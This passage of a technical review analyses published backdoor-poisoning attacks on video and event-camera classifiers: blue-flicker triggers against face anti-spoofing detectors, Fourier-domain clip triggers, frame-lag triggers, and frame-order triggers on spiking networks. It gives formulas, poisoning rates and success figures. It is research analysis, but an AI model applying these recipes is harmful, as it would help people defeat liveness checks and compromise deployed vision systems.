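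### Weak flicker in training, strong flicker at test time

The buyer has time to inspect the training videos, but the system at an unattended door has to decide immediately. Guo and colleagues therefore used a flicker strength of D = 0.07 in training and strengths from 0.07 to 0.3 at test time, with the same rhythm. Bhalerao and colleagues had already varied the strength in this way.

This works because the network in the example above learns to treat an alternation of 17 brightness levels as a sign of a live person, and an alternation of 72 levels has the same form and will usually produce a larger response in the same filters.

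Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, examined this systematically for seven kinds of image trigger, including SIG's sine-wave stripes. Models trained on weak triggers generally responded to stronger ones at least as well as models trained at the matching strength, but models trained on strong triggers often ignored weak ones. If the training trigger is too weak for the model to learn a backdoor, a stronger trigger at test time cannot create one. When the team trained a network on handwritten digits with the faintest version of a white square, the success rate stayed near 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits, however bright they made the square at test time.

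### Choosing live videos that are hard to recognize

When videos with the flicker are correctly labelled "live", the network is less likely to learn the flicker, because it can usually recognise a live video from the face alone. Guo and colleagues therefore chose the live videos that were hardest to recognise as live. The attacker trains a substitute detector on the same dataset and uses it to estimate the probability of "live" for every live training video. The attacker then adds the flicker to the videos with the lowest probabilities, up to the chosen class poisoning rate.

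By the gradient argument from clean-label patches, a live video with p = 0.6 produces a gradient forty times as large as one with p = 0.99, and the network can easily learn the flicker in response.

*Wicked Oddities* (2024) supports this with CIFAR-10 experiments that added the SIG trigger to 10% of the target class. The attack succeeded more often when the poisoned images came from the harder part of the class.

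Guo and colleagues also tried an optional step they call ground-truth feature suppression. Before adding the flicker, the attacker uses the substitute model to weaken the ground-truth features of the selected videos, much as Zhao and colleagues did with their clips. Each pixel value changes by less than 0.01, which Guo and colleagues consider invisible.

The substitute can have a different architecture from the victim's network. Guo and colleagues built theirs from AlexNet, a 2012 image network, followed by an LSTM, and used it to attack two other architectures.

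### Success rates on the main network

They mainly attacked a ResNet18-LSTM, a CNN+LSTM that takes 50 frames per video. The training set, again from Replay-Attack, had 410 live videos and 1,200 replayed ones. All the training videos with flicker had D = 0.07. The test set included 1,600 replayed videos of people who did not appear in training. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the weakest and strongest test signals.

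| Choice of live videos | D at test time | Class poisoning rate 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.07 | 2.46 | 2.18 | 2.22 | 1.87 | 6.71 |
| Random | 0.3 | 5.41 | 4.97 | 4.90 | 6.84 | 27.21 |
| Hard examples | 0.07 | 2.18 | 16.63 | 52.37 | 74.75 | 92.83 |
| Hard examples | 0.3 | 5.20 | 48.21 | 79.18 | 97.61 | 100 |
| Hard examples, suppressed | 0.07 | 2.50 | 5.63 | 63.38 | 80.18 | 89.65 |
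| Hard examples, suppressed | 0.3 | 5.70 | 25.28 | 99.35 | 98.81 | 99.06 |

The attack hardly works with random selection. Even when half of the live videos flicker and the test signal is strong, only 27% of replays get through. Selecting hard examples raises that to 100% with the same trigger and number of altered videos. The comparison isolates the effect of selection well, because replays that pass only because strong flicker distorts them should pass at a similar rate in both cases.

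Switching to blue does not seem to have made the trigger more powerful. The older brightness trigger had a success rate of just over 50% when a random half of the live class was altered, and the blue one did worse under similar conditions. The networks differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but blue seems to help by hiding the trigger, while the higher success rate comes from the choice of which videos to alter.

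Selection does not help at a class poisoning rate of 0.1, where the attacker alters 41 videos and every method's success rate stays below 6%. For hard examples with the strong signal, the success rate rises to 48% at a poisoning rate of 0.2 and to 79% at 0.3. A poisoning rate of 0.3 means altering 123 videos, about 7.6% of the whole training set.

The suppression step has mixed effects. At 0.3 it raises the success rate from 79% to 99%, but at 0.2 it lowers it from 48% to 25%, and at 0.5 it makes almost no difference. An attacker who cannot test the victim's network beforehand therefore cannot know whether suppression will help. Guo and colleagues suggest that the step hides the features that the substitute uses, while a network trained on the altered videos may rely on different features of live faces. They report one success rate for each setting and no spread over repeated training runs,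 so some of the variation may also be due to chance.

### A 3D network and a second dataset

Guo and colleagues then changed the victim model to I3D and, in another experiment, changed the dataset to MSU-MFSD, which is smaller, with 165 live and 485 replayed training videos. These are the percentage success rates at a class poisoning rate of 0.3.

| Test | D at test time | Random | Hard examples | Hard examples, suppressed |
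|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, Replay-Attack | 0.07 | 14.41 | 92.10 | 94.24 |
| I3D, Replay-Attack | 0.3 | 91.55 | 100 | 99.94 |
| MSU-MFSD | 0.07 | 17.30 | 40.48 | 29.79 |
| MSU-MFSD | 0.3 | 59.74 | 87.45 | 78.74 |

I3D was the easiest target. With hard examples, it accepted 92% of replays even when the test signal was as weak as the one in training, so an attacker would not need visible flicker. Guo and colleagues take the results as a sign that 3D networks are easier to backdoor in this way than LSTM networks. I3D's design partly supports this, since a filter that spans neighbouring frames can respond directly to the difference between a normal frame and one with less blue, whereas the LSTM receives only a summary of each frame. But their I3D was also pretrained on Kinetics videos and trained with different settings, so the difference in design may not be the only cause.

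The 91.55% success rate for random selection on I3D calls for more caution, because the same strength and class poisoning rate gave less than 5% on the LSTM network. The poisoning may have worked better on I3D, or strong blue flicker may cause errors in I3D even without a backdoor, as strong brightness flicker did in the clean detector in 2019. The success rate of the same flicker on a clean I3D model would distinguish these explanations, but Guo and colleagues do not report it. The results for the weak signal are more informative. At D = 0.07, random selection reached 14% and hard examples 92% on the same test videos, so distortion cannot explain the difference.

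The attack was less reliable on MSU-MFSD. Suppression again had mixed effects with the strong test signal, lowering the success rate from 87% to 79% at a class poisoning rate of 0.3 and raising it from 87% to 98% at 0.4.

### The cost in clean accuracy

A normal ResNet18-LSTM classified about 99% of the clean test videos correctly. Poisoning randomly chosen videos left that figure unchanged. Poisoning hard examples lowered it to 97.63% at a class poisoning rate of 0.3 and to 96.24% at 0.4. With suppression, it fell to 96.66% and 95.96% at the same two rates.

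I3D's accuracy was also 99% without poisoning, but hard examples reduced it more, to 94.49% at a rate of 0.3 and 93.24% at 0.4. Guo and colleagues state that the loss stays below 5% up to a rate of 0.4, but I3D lost 5.76 percentage points at that rate. On MSU-MFSD, accuracy fell from 96.9% to 94.25% at 0.3 and to 96.18% at 0.4.

These losses are large relative to the error rate of a good detector. I3D went from about one mistake in 100 videos to between five and seven in 100. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect on this dataset might well become suspicious, but a buyer with a new private dataset would have no known accuracy for comparison.

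The way the attacker selects videos probably causes most of the loss in accuracy. The attacker adds flicker to the live videos that are hardest to recognize, so the network trains on few hard live videos without it. The network can then learn to accept such faces only when they flicker. Random selection leaves plenty of hard live videos clean, which would explain why it did not cause a similar loss on the LSTM network. If so, the extra errors should mostly be rejections of real people, but Guo and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which does not separate these errors from accepted replays.

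The face-recognition network identified every face correctly at all four trigger strengths, so a replay that passed the detector would also pass as the right person. This test was easy, however, because the network was trained on other frames of the same 100 videos, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical apart from the flicker.

### What the attacker needs

The blue-channel attack shows that temporal flicker can work without false labels, whereas the brightness trigger barely worked without them. However, high success rates required altering at least 30% of the live class. The attacker also has to see all or most of the training data to rank the videos, but does not need to know the victim model's architecture. A company that collects the whole dataset for a client would have that access, unlike someone who contributes a few videos to a shared collection.

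With a strong test signal (D = 0.3), a person watching the replay would notice the flicker, so the attack would be risky at a staffed border gate. But rebroadcast detectors mainly protect unattended systems, where nobody is watching. On the LSTM network, the attacker could also use a weaker signal by poisoning more videos, since poisoning half the live class gave a success rate of 92.83% at D = 0.07.

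Guo and colleagues' network might not respond if the flicker began one frame later than in their videos, and an attacker who holds a screen up to a camera cannot choose which frame the detector takes first. They cut each video to 50 frames and then added flicker that always began with a normal frame, so the even-numbered frames always had less blue. The last layers of the ResNet18-LSTM weight the outputs for each of the 50 positions separately, so they could have learned which positions should have less blue. Bhalerao and colleagues added their flicker to whole videos before cutting them into short sequences, so their network had to recognize the rhythm from different starting points.

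The results also don't show how well flicker works with many classes. In Replay-Attack, live videos make up a quarter of the training set, so 30% of the class is a substantial number of examples, whereas 30% of one class in UCF-101 would be about 30 clips. Telling live video from replayed video also depends on fine differences in colour and texture, so training for that task already encourages sensitivity to small colour changes, more than training for action recognition does. Bhalerao and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that only tests with more classes would show whether their method carries over. Guo and colleagues describe their method as general but also tested it only on live against replayed faces.

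### Work since 2022

Later research has developed the parts of this attack separately. The choice of hard examples has advanced furthest, mostly on still images. Wu and colleagues counted how often a network's answer for each training picture changed from right to wrong during training, and chose to poison the pictures with the highest counts. In their tests on CIFAR-10, they poisoned 1% of the training set, or 10% of the target class. One of their triggers reduces only the number of shades of blue. The attack with this trigger succeeded 1.37% of the time when the pictures were chosen at random and 74.39% of the time when they were chosen by this count.

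They raised this to 82.54% by also preferring pictures that the network confused with many wrong classes. Clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 95% throughout. This suggests that using hard examples need not reduce accuracy much when the attacker alters a smaller share of the class. The second refinement would be useless against a rebroadcast detector, where there is only one wrong class, but it could help in action recognition.

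Recent work on face authentication has mostly ignored flicker. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes research on backdoors in spoofing detection as notably limited. The attack it presents works on single images. It embeds the features of one picture of a replayed face almost invisibly in live training images, which teaches the detector to accept that picture as live. One detector, trained on printed photographs and tested on screens, accepted the chosen picture almost 100% of the time at an injection rate of 50%. In another test, a different detector also reached nearly 100%, but the first could not do so without losing accuracy. Attacks on face detectors with correct labels thus still tend to need a large share of altered data, even when the trigger has no temporal element.

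The closest successor to the flicker trigger is *Flashy Backdoor* (2024), which uses a flashing light against networks that process event-camera data and reproduces the trigger with a household flashlight and a laser pointer. A flash stands out far more in event-camera data than a 14% dip in blue does in ordinary video. The success rates for blue flicker in ordinary video still come from an LSTM network and I3D. It is unclear how well newer video transformers would learn this trigger, particularly since the encoders tested in 2026 differed so much in sensitivity to frame order.

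## Faint patterns spread across a clip by a frequency transform

Blue flicker changes every pixel of a frame by the same factor. Li and colleagues designed a trigger that also varies across the picture and changes most pixels too little for a viewer to notice. They meant it to get past defences that examine frames one at a time, and they argue that only a combination of faint patterns in successive frames activates the backdoor. The AAAI artificial intelligence conference published the final version of their paper in March 2024.

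The idea comes from still images. According to *WPDA* (2024), FTrojan's designers found that a small change to an image's frequency content spreads a disturbance over the whole image. Hammoud and colleagues applied FTrojan to each video frame separately, and Li and colleagues later transformed the whole clip at once, with time as a third dimension.

### How a frequency transform describes a clip

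The Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Take a single pixel over eight frames, numbered 0 to 7, with a brightness of 100 in each. The transform describes these eight values by eight coefficients, r0 to r7, and the formula

xn = (1/8)·Σk rk·e^(2πikn/8)

turns them back into the brightness of frame n. The coefficient rk sets the strength of a wave that completes k cycles over the clip. A constant pixel contains no waves, so r0 is 800 and the other seven coefficients are 0.

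Adding 16 to r1 and transforming back adds 2·e^(2πin/8) to frame n, a complex number whose real part is 2·cos(2πn/8). Keeping the real part and rounding to whole levels gives the pixel a brightness of 102, 101, 100, 99, 98, 99, 100, 101 over the eight frames. Changing one coefficient has added a small wave across all eight frames, and the pixel changes by at most 2 of the 256 brightness levels in any frame.

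Complex numbers appear because the coefficients of a real video come in matching pairs, here r1 and r7, and the attacker has changed only one of them. Li and colleagues take the magnitude of each complex number to get a real brightness. For a bright pixel, this gives almost the same result as taking the real part. For a black pixel, the magnitude is 2 in every frame, so the wave becomes a slight, constant brightening.

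Transforming a whole clip uses waves in three directions, so each coefficient has three indices. The first, k0, counts cycles over the length of the clip, while k1 and k2 count cycles down and across the picture. If k1 and k2 are both 0, the wave makes the whole frame flicker, as in the attacks on face authentication. If k0 is 0, the wave is a set of still stripes like those of SIG. Most other combinations give stripes that drift across the picture.

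### Building the trigger

Li and colleagues describe the method for any set of basis videos b1, b2, …, bN that can be added together in the right amounts to make any clip. For the Fourier transform, the basis videos are the waves just described. The attacker writes a clip as v = Σn rn·bn, chooses a set I of basis videos and adds a fixed amount δ to their coefficients:

v′ = Π(Σn (rn + δ·1[n ∈ I])·bn).

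Here 1[n ∈ I] is 1 for the chosen basis videos and 0 for the rest, and Π maps every pixel to a valid whole number from 0 to 255. Because the sum is linear, the attacker in effect adds the same faint video, δ times the sum of the chosen basis videos, to every clip.

In the main experiments, the attacker altered ten adjacent temporal frequencies, listed as 35 to 44. The attacker combined each with the same 25 vertical and 25 horizontal frequencies, chosen at random, and added 50,000 to each of the resulting 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 coefficients. The inverse transform divides by the number of pixel values in the clip, which is 32 × 224 × 224, or about 1.6 million, so each altered coefficient adds a wave of only 0.03 brightness levels. The trigger is the sum of all 6,250 waves.

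### Success on four networks and three datasets

Li and colleagues selected 20% of the training clips in each class, added the trigger and gave the altered clips the target class's label. Their formula adds these clips to the clean training set. If the originals also stayed in that set, about 17% of the final training data was poisoned.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on SlowFast, R(2+1)D, I3D and S3D, another 3D network that separates its filters over space from those over time. Besides UCF-101 and HMDB-51, they used 50 classes from a Greek Sign Language dataset (GSL), in which each clip shows one sign. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent and the drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a network trained without poisoning.

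| Network | UCF-101, success | UCF-101, accuracy lost | HMDB-51, success | HMDB-51, accuracy lost | GSL, success | GSL, accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowFast | 97.9 | 3.5 | 97.6 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 5.7 |
| R(2+1)D | 99.4 | 7.5 | 99.6 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
| S3D | 96.9 | 0.3 | 90.4 | 1.8 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
| I3D | 97.3 | 1.5 | 85.0 | 7.6 | 99.5 | 2.0 |

The average loss of accuracy is 3.1 points, but three of the twelve networks lost more than five.

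The trigger is no stronger than simpler ones, so any advantage it has must lie in concealment. On SlowFast and UCF-101, it reached 97.9%, while the five image triggers from Hammoud and colleagues' study ranged from 83.4% for FTrojan to 99.9% for SIG.

Li and colleagues also tried other sets of basis videos. With a cosine or wavelet transform, the attack's success rate on UCF-101 and HMDB-51 ranged from 96.5% to 99.9%. The cosine version did much better than the Fourier one on I3D with HMDB-51, reaching 96.8% while lowering accuracy by 0.9 points. On R(2+1)D, the cosine and wavelet transforms each lowered accuracy by about ten points on both datasets. A transform built from random matrices, tested only on SlowFast with UCF-101, reached 90.5%, so the attack does not depend on using waves.

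They tested one transformer, TimeSformer, on eight-frame UCF-101 clips. The Fourier trigger succeeded 97.8% of the time, with clean accuracy of 93.2%, and the cosine trigger succeeded 99.9% of the time, with clean accuracy of 92.2%. They don't report accuracy for a TimeSformer without a backdoor, so the backdoor's effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

### Poisoning rate and strength

With 5% of the training data poisoned, the Fourier trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time on SlowFast and R(2+1)D. At 1%, it still succeeded about 80% of the time on R(2+1)D, but the other networks hardly learned it. R(2+1)D also learned the backdoor before it learned to classify clean clips, which may be related to its large loss of accuracy.

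A second series of tests varied the number of altered coefficients at a fixed poisoning rate of 5%. With 625 coefficients per temporal frequency, the success rate was around 80% for SlowFast and R(2+1)D, compared with more than 90% at nominally the same settings in the first series. The difference roughly indicates how much results can vary with the random choice of frequencies and the training run, which Li and colleagues do not otherwise report. S3D did not learn the backdoor until 7,225 coefficients per temporal frequency were altered, about 14% of those available.

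Success also rose as Li and colleagues increased δ from 50 to 500,000, with most of the gain above 5,000. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers probably explains this. At δ = 5,000, the root-mean-square change is 0.17 brightness levels, and rounding removes most of it. At 50,000, the change is about 1.7 levels.

### Visibility and survival under editing

Li and colleagues estimated how visible the trigger is with two standard measures of image quality. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels, is 10·log10(255²/E), where E is the mean squared change in pixel value, so a fall of 10 dB means E is ten times as large. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical pictures.

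A small square in one corner scores well on both measures because most of the picture is unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore also computed the measures in 28-by-28-pixel windows and based their comparison on the worst window.

| Trigger | PSNR, worst window | PSNR, average | SSIM, worst window | SSIM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 41.55 | 42.87 | 0.972 | 0.983 |
| FTrojan | 47.42 | 48.03 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
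| WaNet | 34.29 | 38.82 | 0.842 | 0.933 |
| BadNet | 36.31 | 97.16 | 0.173 | 0.987 |

Blend and SIG had much lower PSNRs in their worst windows, 20 for one and 29 for the other. The paper's two tables differ on which value belongs to which method.

By these measures, the Fourier trigger is harder to see than every image trigger except FTrojan. But neither measure accounts for changes over time. A pattern that is strong in a few frames and nearly absent from the rest gets the same PSNR as one spread evenly at the same total strength, although people would probably notice the first more easily. Li and colleagues did not test the trigger on human viewers.

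Lossy compression discards detail that people barely see, so it might remove a trigger this faint. Li and colleagues tested compression and other edits on triggered videos. The attack's success rate fell by 3.28 percentage points with compression, 5.31 with added noise and 5.78 with brightening. Random cropping, rotation and blurring raised it slightly but cut clean accuracy by 18 to 33 points. After such a drop in accuracy, the model might have assigned some of these clips to the target class even if they had no trigger. Running the same edits on clips without the trigger would show how often this happens.

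FTrojan did far worse on compressed still images. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) reports an average success rate of 24.77% over three datasets after neural image compression. Adding a step to preserve the high-frequency detail that carries the trigger brought the rate back to about 91% or 92%. The two results are hard to compare because Li and colleagues do not state how strongly they compressed their videos. Their trigger also uses randomly chosen spatial frequencies, whereas FTrojan uses middle and high ones, which compression tends to remove first.

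### The trigger is a pulse at the start of the clip

Li and colleagues describe the trigger as distributed across the whole video, which is true of each wave but not of their sum. In the eight-frame example, suppose the attacker adds 16 to all eight coefficients instead of one. Every wave starts at its peak in frame 0, so the changes add up to 16 there. In every other frame, the waves are at different points in their cycles and cancel exactly. The pixel is 116 in the first frame and 100 in the other seven.

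Ten adjacent frequencies out of 32 produce a slightly wider pulse. The calculation that follows is this reference's own, based on the published settings. Adding the same real amount to temporal frequencies k0 to k0 + 9 multiplies the pattern in frame n by a factor proportional to

Σj e^(2πi(k0 + j)n/N), with j from 0 to 9.

The energy in the frame is the square of this sum's magnitude:

E(n) = [sin(10πn/N) / sin(πn/N)]²,

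which equals 100 at n = 0. Over all frames, E(n) adds up to 10N, or 320 for a clip of 32 frames.

| Frame | E(n) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 31.3% |
| 1 and 31 | 72.0 each | 22.5% each |
| 2 and 30 | 22.4 each | 7.0% each |
| The other 27 frames together | 31.2 | 9.8% |

The first three and last two of the 32 frames contain 90% of the energy. The pulse wraps around because the Fourier transform treats a clip as a loop, in which the last frame comes just before the first.

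Taking the magnitude of the complex numbers hardly alters these shares in bright parts of the picture, because the waves' phases vary from pixel to pixel and the differences average out. The average change is about 5.5 brightness levels in the first frame and 0.6 in the 27 quieter frames, where rounding would erase much of the change. The first frame would have a PSNR of about 33, well below the average of 42.87 for the whole trigger.

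The published formula adds the same real number to every coefficient, which makes the waves peak together. An attacker could avoid the resulting pulse by giving each coefficient a different random phase.

The wavelet version is even less spread out. Each of its basis videos covers only two neighbouring frames, and the attacker altered those numbered 12 to 21 in time, at every position in the picture. By the formula in the appendix, the changes within each block of 2×2 pixels over two frames cancel in seven of the eight places and add up in the eighth. With δ = 10, this brightens one pixel in four by about 28 levels in frames 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and leaves the other 27 frames unchanged. Enlarging any of the five brightened frames would show a regular grid of dots.

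### Frequencies that a 32-frame clip does not have

A transform of 32 frames has temporal frequencies 0 to 31, but Li and colleagues give a band of 35 to 44 for 32-frame clips in both the 2023 and published versions of their paper. A misprint is unlikely, because the appendix also describes tests with bands that start at 60 and 90.

Frequencies repeat after 32, so 35 to 44 could act as 3 to 12. But the bands starting at 60 and 90 would then wrap round to include the very lowest frequencies, which fits poorly with the finding that the attack generally weakened as the frequency rose. A clip of 100 frames or more could hold all the listed bands, but it does not match the visibility figures. Adding 50,000 to each of 6,250 coefficients should give a PSNR of about 43.3 in a clip of 32 frames, close to the reported average of 42.87, and about 53 in a clip of 100 frames before rounding. Only the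 program that produced the clips could resolve this discrepancy.

The pulse's width depends on how many adjacent frequencies the attacker alters. With ten, about 90% of the pulse's energy falls within a tenth of the clip on either side of the first frame, whatever the clip's length. The paper omits the usual factor of 2π from the Fourier basis. If the program did the same, the pulse would be broader, but the first 13 of 32 frames would still hold about 90% of its energy.

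### Collateral damage

The backdoor also responds to frequencies that were not used in training, which Li and colleagues call collateral damage. They trained networks with the temporal band from 35 to 44, then moved its ten frequencies up or down at test time without changing the horizontal and vertical frequencies. Lower bands activated the backdoor in all four networks. Higher bands gradually lost their effect, though SlowFast's success rate fell quickly above about 50 while R(2+1)D's stayed high.

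Their explanation is that forcing pixels into the valid range slightly disturbs all the other frequencies. During training, the network may have learned this side effect along with the intended pattern. The affected frequencies were mostly in the low range for the Fourier version and the middle range for the cosine version.

The pulse suggests another explanation, that a network may have learned to recognize the texture in the first frame. Every wave over time peaks in frame 0 whatever its frequency, so moving the band leaves the first frame of the triggered clip unchanged. In each of the other frames, the energy stays the same and only the phase of the pattern changes. A network that recognized the first frame's texture would therefore respond to any band of ten adjacent frequencies, much as R(2+1)D did. SlowFast's drop above 50 does not fit a response to the first frame alone, so the neighbouring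 frames must matter to that network. Both explanations may be partly right.

Collateral damage makes the backdoor less selective. To make it more selective, the attacker might need to add training examples that contain patterns nearly matching the trigger but keep their correct labels. The warping attack WaNet includes this as an option called noise mode, and Li and colleagues suspect that a backdoored model without such a safeguard is easier to detect.

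### Whether the networks learned a pattern over time

The trigger combines each of its ten temporal frequencies with the same 625 spatial ones, so it is the product of a curve over time and a fixed texture over the picture. Every frame contains that texture, though its strength and phase vary. It is strongest in the first frame, where a network could learn it without comparing frames. Unless the networks turn out to need several frames, the Fourier trigger is closer to a frame-varying trigger than to a temporal one.

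Li and colleagues did not run two simple tests that would show what the networks learned. The first is to put the trigger in frame 0 only. If the success rate stays near 98%, the network is recognizing a texture. The second is to shuffle the frames of both triggered and clean clips, with the clean clips as a control because shuffling also disrupts the action. If only the triggered clips are then classified as the target class, the backdoor does not depend on frame order.

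Their test of cutting triggered clips from 32 frames to 16 cannot replace these. The attack's success rate on S3D fell by only about half a percentage point, but keeping every second frame preserves half of the trigger's energy, and about 90% of that half lies in the two or three kept frames nearest the start of the loop. A network that had learned only the texture in those frames would do just as well on this test.

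The same weakness is more severe in the TimeSformer result. An eight-frame clip has only eight temporal frequencies, so a band of ten covers all of them and counts two twice. If Li and colleagues used the same band there, the waves cancel almost completely outside frame 0, which holds 89% of the energy. The high success rate would then show that a transformer can learn a faint texture in a single frame.

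The position of the pulse could also matter outside the laboratory. In the experiments, the trigger was added to clips already cut to the network's input length, so the pulse always began at the first frame. If an attacker added the trigger to a long recording and the system then took a clip from the middle, the clip would miss most of the trigger.

*BadDreamer* (2026) includes an experiment closer to what is needed. It attacks driving world models, which predict the next stretch of video from a few recent frames. To test whether the backdoor depends on continued exposure to the trigger, the experiment compares inputs with the trigger in all four recent frames to inputs with it in only the last two, keeping the training target the same. A similar test of the Fourier trigger would have to remove the first and last few frames in particular, because removing middle frames would take away very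 little of the trigger.

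## Triggers made from frame order, speed and timing

A timing trigger changes only the order or speed of the recorded content, or the moment when it appears. The frequency trigger, by contrast, adds a texture to the picture, and a network may learn that texture from one or two frames.

### Frame lag in ordinary video

Hammoud and colleagues looked for triggers that a viewer would mistake for an ordinary fault. One of them is frame lag, in which the video freezes for a moment. They altered two frames in each poisoned UCF-101 clip and three in each clip from HMDB-51 or Kinetics-Sounds. They give no formula, but if each altered frame repeats the last one before the freeze, the sequence changes like this:

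| Version | Frames shown |
|---|---|
| Original | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 |
| Two-frame lag | 1 2 3 3 3 6 7 8 9 10 |
| Three-frame lag | 1 2 3 3 3 3 7 8 9 10 |

Every frame is still an untouched picture from the recording. The action stops, then jumps ahead to where it would have been.

They also tested motion blur and compression glitches, each applied to five frames. The table gives attack success rates (%) for I3D with false labels and a 10% poisoning rate.

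| Trigger | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame lag | 97.20 | 98.76 | 98.19 |
| Motion blur | 99.92 | 97.52 | 99.22 |
| Compression glitch | 99.87 | 99.22 | 98.51 |

Lag, blur and compression glitches work about equally well as triggers, but only lag is a timing trigger. Blur and compression glitches distort the picture, so someone who paused the video on an affected frame would see the fault.

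A 3D network can detect a freeze with a simple filter that gives weight −1 to one frame and +1 to the next, so that it outputs the difference between them. This difference is exactly zero across the whole picture when the two frames are copies, but camera noise and small movements usually prevent that in other frames. The network may instead have learned to detect the jump that follows the freeze. One could check by testing it on clips that freeze and then resume where they stopped (1 2 3 3 3 4 5) and on clips that skip ahead without freezing (1 2 3 6 7).

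Clip sampling can remove the freeze. A sampler that keeps every second frame of the two-frame lag above takes either 1 3 3 7 9, which still repeats a frame, or 2 3 6 8 10, which has only an uneven step.

The lag trigger lowered I3D's clean accuracy on UCF-101 from 93.95% to 92.94%. The static image triggers that Hammoud and colleagues placed in a single frame lowered it by a similar amount, to between 92.18% and 93.23%, so the loss is probably not specific to lag.

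On Kinetics-Sounds, adding the class scores of the backdoored video network to those of a clean audio network reduced the backdoor's success rate to 63.41%. When one classifier instead learned from the features of both networks, the rate was 98.19%.

### Event cameras and spiking networks

Most research on timing triggers uses event cameras. An ordinary camera records every pixel at fixed intervals, whereas each pixel of an event camera works independently and produces an event when its brightness changes enough. An event has the form (x, y, t, p), where x and y give the pixel's position, t is the time, and p is the polarity, +1 for brighter or −1 for darker. A still scene produces almost no events, while a moving hand produces a dense stream along its edges. To prepare the stream for a network, researchers usually divide the recording into 10 or 16 periods, or bins, and count the events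 of each polarity at every pixel within each bin. The counts from each bin form one frame.

Spiking neural networks are a common choice for such data. Each of their neurons keeps a running total, its membrane potential. In bin τ, the neuron computes

H[τ] = β·V[τ−1] + X[τ],

where X is the new input, V is the potential left from the bin before, and β is a number below 1 that makes old input fade. If H reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V returns to zero. Otherwise, V takes the value of H.

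Suppose β is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the neuron receives two inputs of 0.6. If both arrive in the same bin, H is 1.2 and the neuron fires. If they arrive in successive bins, H is 0.6 and then 0.5·0.6 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the neuron does not fire. The same total input can therefore produce different outputs, so a network of such neurons can react to timing even without filters that span several frames.

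The early attacks on these networks added events instead of moving them. In *Sneaky Spikes*, Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) acted as an outside trainer and used false labels. Their trigger was a square that stayed still, moved two pixels per frame, or sat in the part of the picture with the most activity. In a fourth version, a second network generated faint noise for each frame of each recording. Success rates reached 100%, but on the harder datasets the static square had to be 10% of the picture's size. A static square is also physically unrealistic, because an event camera hardly records an object that stays still.

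Later attacks followed the same approach. *Event Trojan* (2024) injects trigger events into the stream, and *Flashy Backdoor* produces them with real light. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) adds events that build up in an object detector's neurons until the detector produces many false candidates.

### Changing speed, delaying and swapping frames

*T-Backdoor*, from September 2026, instead rearranges the frames that are already there. For a recording with frames x(0) to x(T−1), the triggered version shows

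x̂(t) = x(σ(t)),

where σ is a fixed rule that picks which original frame appears at position t. The speed trigger uses σ(t) = min(⌊r·t⌋, T−1), where r is the playback speed and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The delay trigger uses σ(t) = max(t−d, 0), so the recording starts d frames late and the first frame fills the gap. The swap trigger exchanges n fixed pairs of frames. It sets s = max(1, ⌊T/2n⌋) and swaps frame 2ks with frame 2ks + s, for k from 0 to n−1.

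Most of the experiments used ten frames. The formulas then give these sequences:

| Trigger | Frames shown |
|---|---|
| None | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 |
| Speed, r = 0.1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Speed, r = 0.5 | 0 0 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 |
| Speed, r = 1.2 | 0 1 2 3 4 6 7 8 9 9 |
| Speed, r = 2.3 | 0 2 4 6 9 9 9 9 9 9 |
| Delay, d = 1 | 0 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Swap, one pair | 5 1 2 3 4 0 6 7 8 9 |
| Swap, five pairs | 1 0 3 2 5 4 7 6 9 8 |

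The researchers used false labels and three datasets made by filming still pictures with an event camera: handwritten digits (N-MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR10-DVS) and photographs of objects in 101 classes (N-Caltech101). At a poisoning rate of 10%, nearly every version succeeded almost 100% of the time. The version with speed r = 1.2, which only drops frame 5 and repeats frame 9, succeeded slightly less often, between 96% and 98% of the time.

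Clean accuracy did not fall noticeably on N-MNIST, and on the other two datasets it usually fell by one to three percentage points. Swapping three or more pairs on N-Caltech101 lowered it by four to nine percentage points.

Lower poisoning rates show larger differences between the triggers. These are the success rates on CIFAR10-DVS, in per cent:

| Poisoning rate | Speed, r = 0.1 | Delay, d = 1 | Swap, one pair |
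|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.0 | 75.7 | 52.2 |
| 2% | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.9 |
| 5% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| 10% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The speed trigger's perfect score at 1% is weak evidence that the network responds to speed, because at r = 0.1 a ten-frame recording becomes a single frame shown ten times. All the other speed and delay triggers in these tests also contain at least one exact repeat, which noise makes very unlikely in a real event recording. The network may therefore have learned to detect repeats, as I3D may have done with frame lag. Playing a longer recording faster and dividing it into new bins would test for a response to speed itself, because it would leave no repeats.

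The swap is the cleanest test of frame order because it keeps every frame exactly once. It needed the most poisoned data, but still reached 98.7% when the attacker altered 5% of the recordings. Frame order alone can therefore act as a backdoor trigger, at least in a spiking network trained on false labels.

The networks could also distinguish some triggers of the same kind. At a poisoning rate of 20%, they learned to assign each delay from one to five frames to a different class, with an average success rate above 99% on all three datasets. Swaps were harder to distinguish. With three swap patterns and three target classes on N-Caltech101, the average success rate stayed near 66% however much data the attacker poisoned, as one would expect if one of the patterns never worked.

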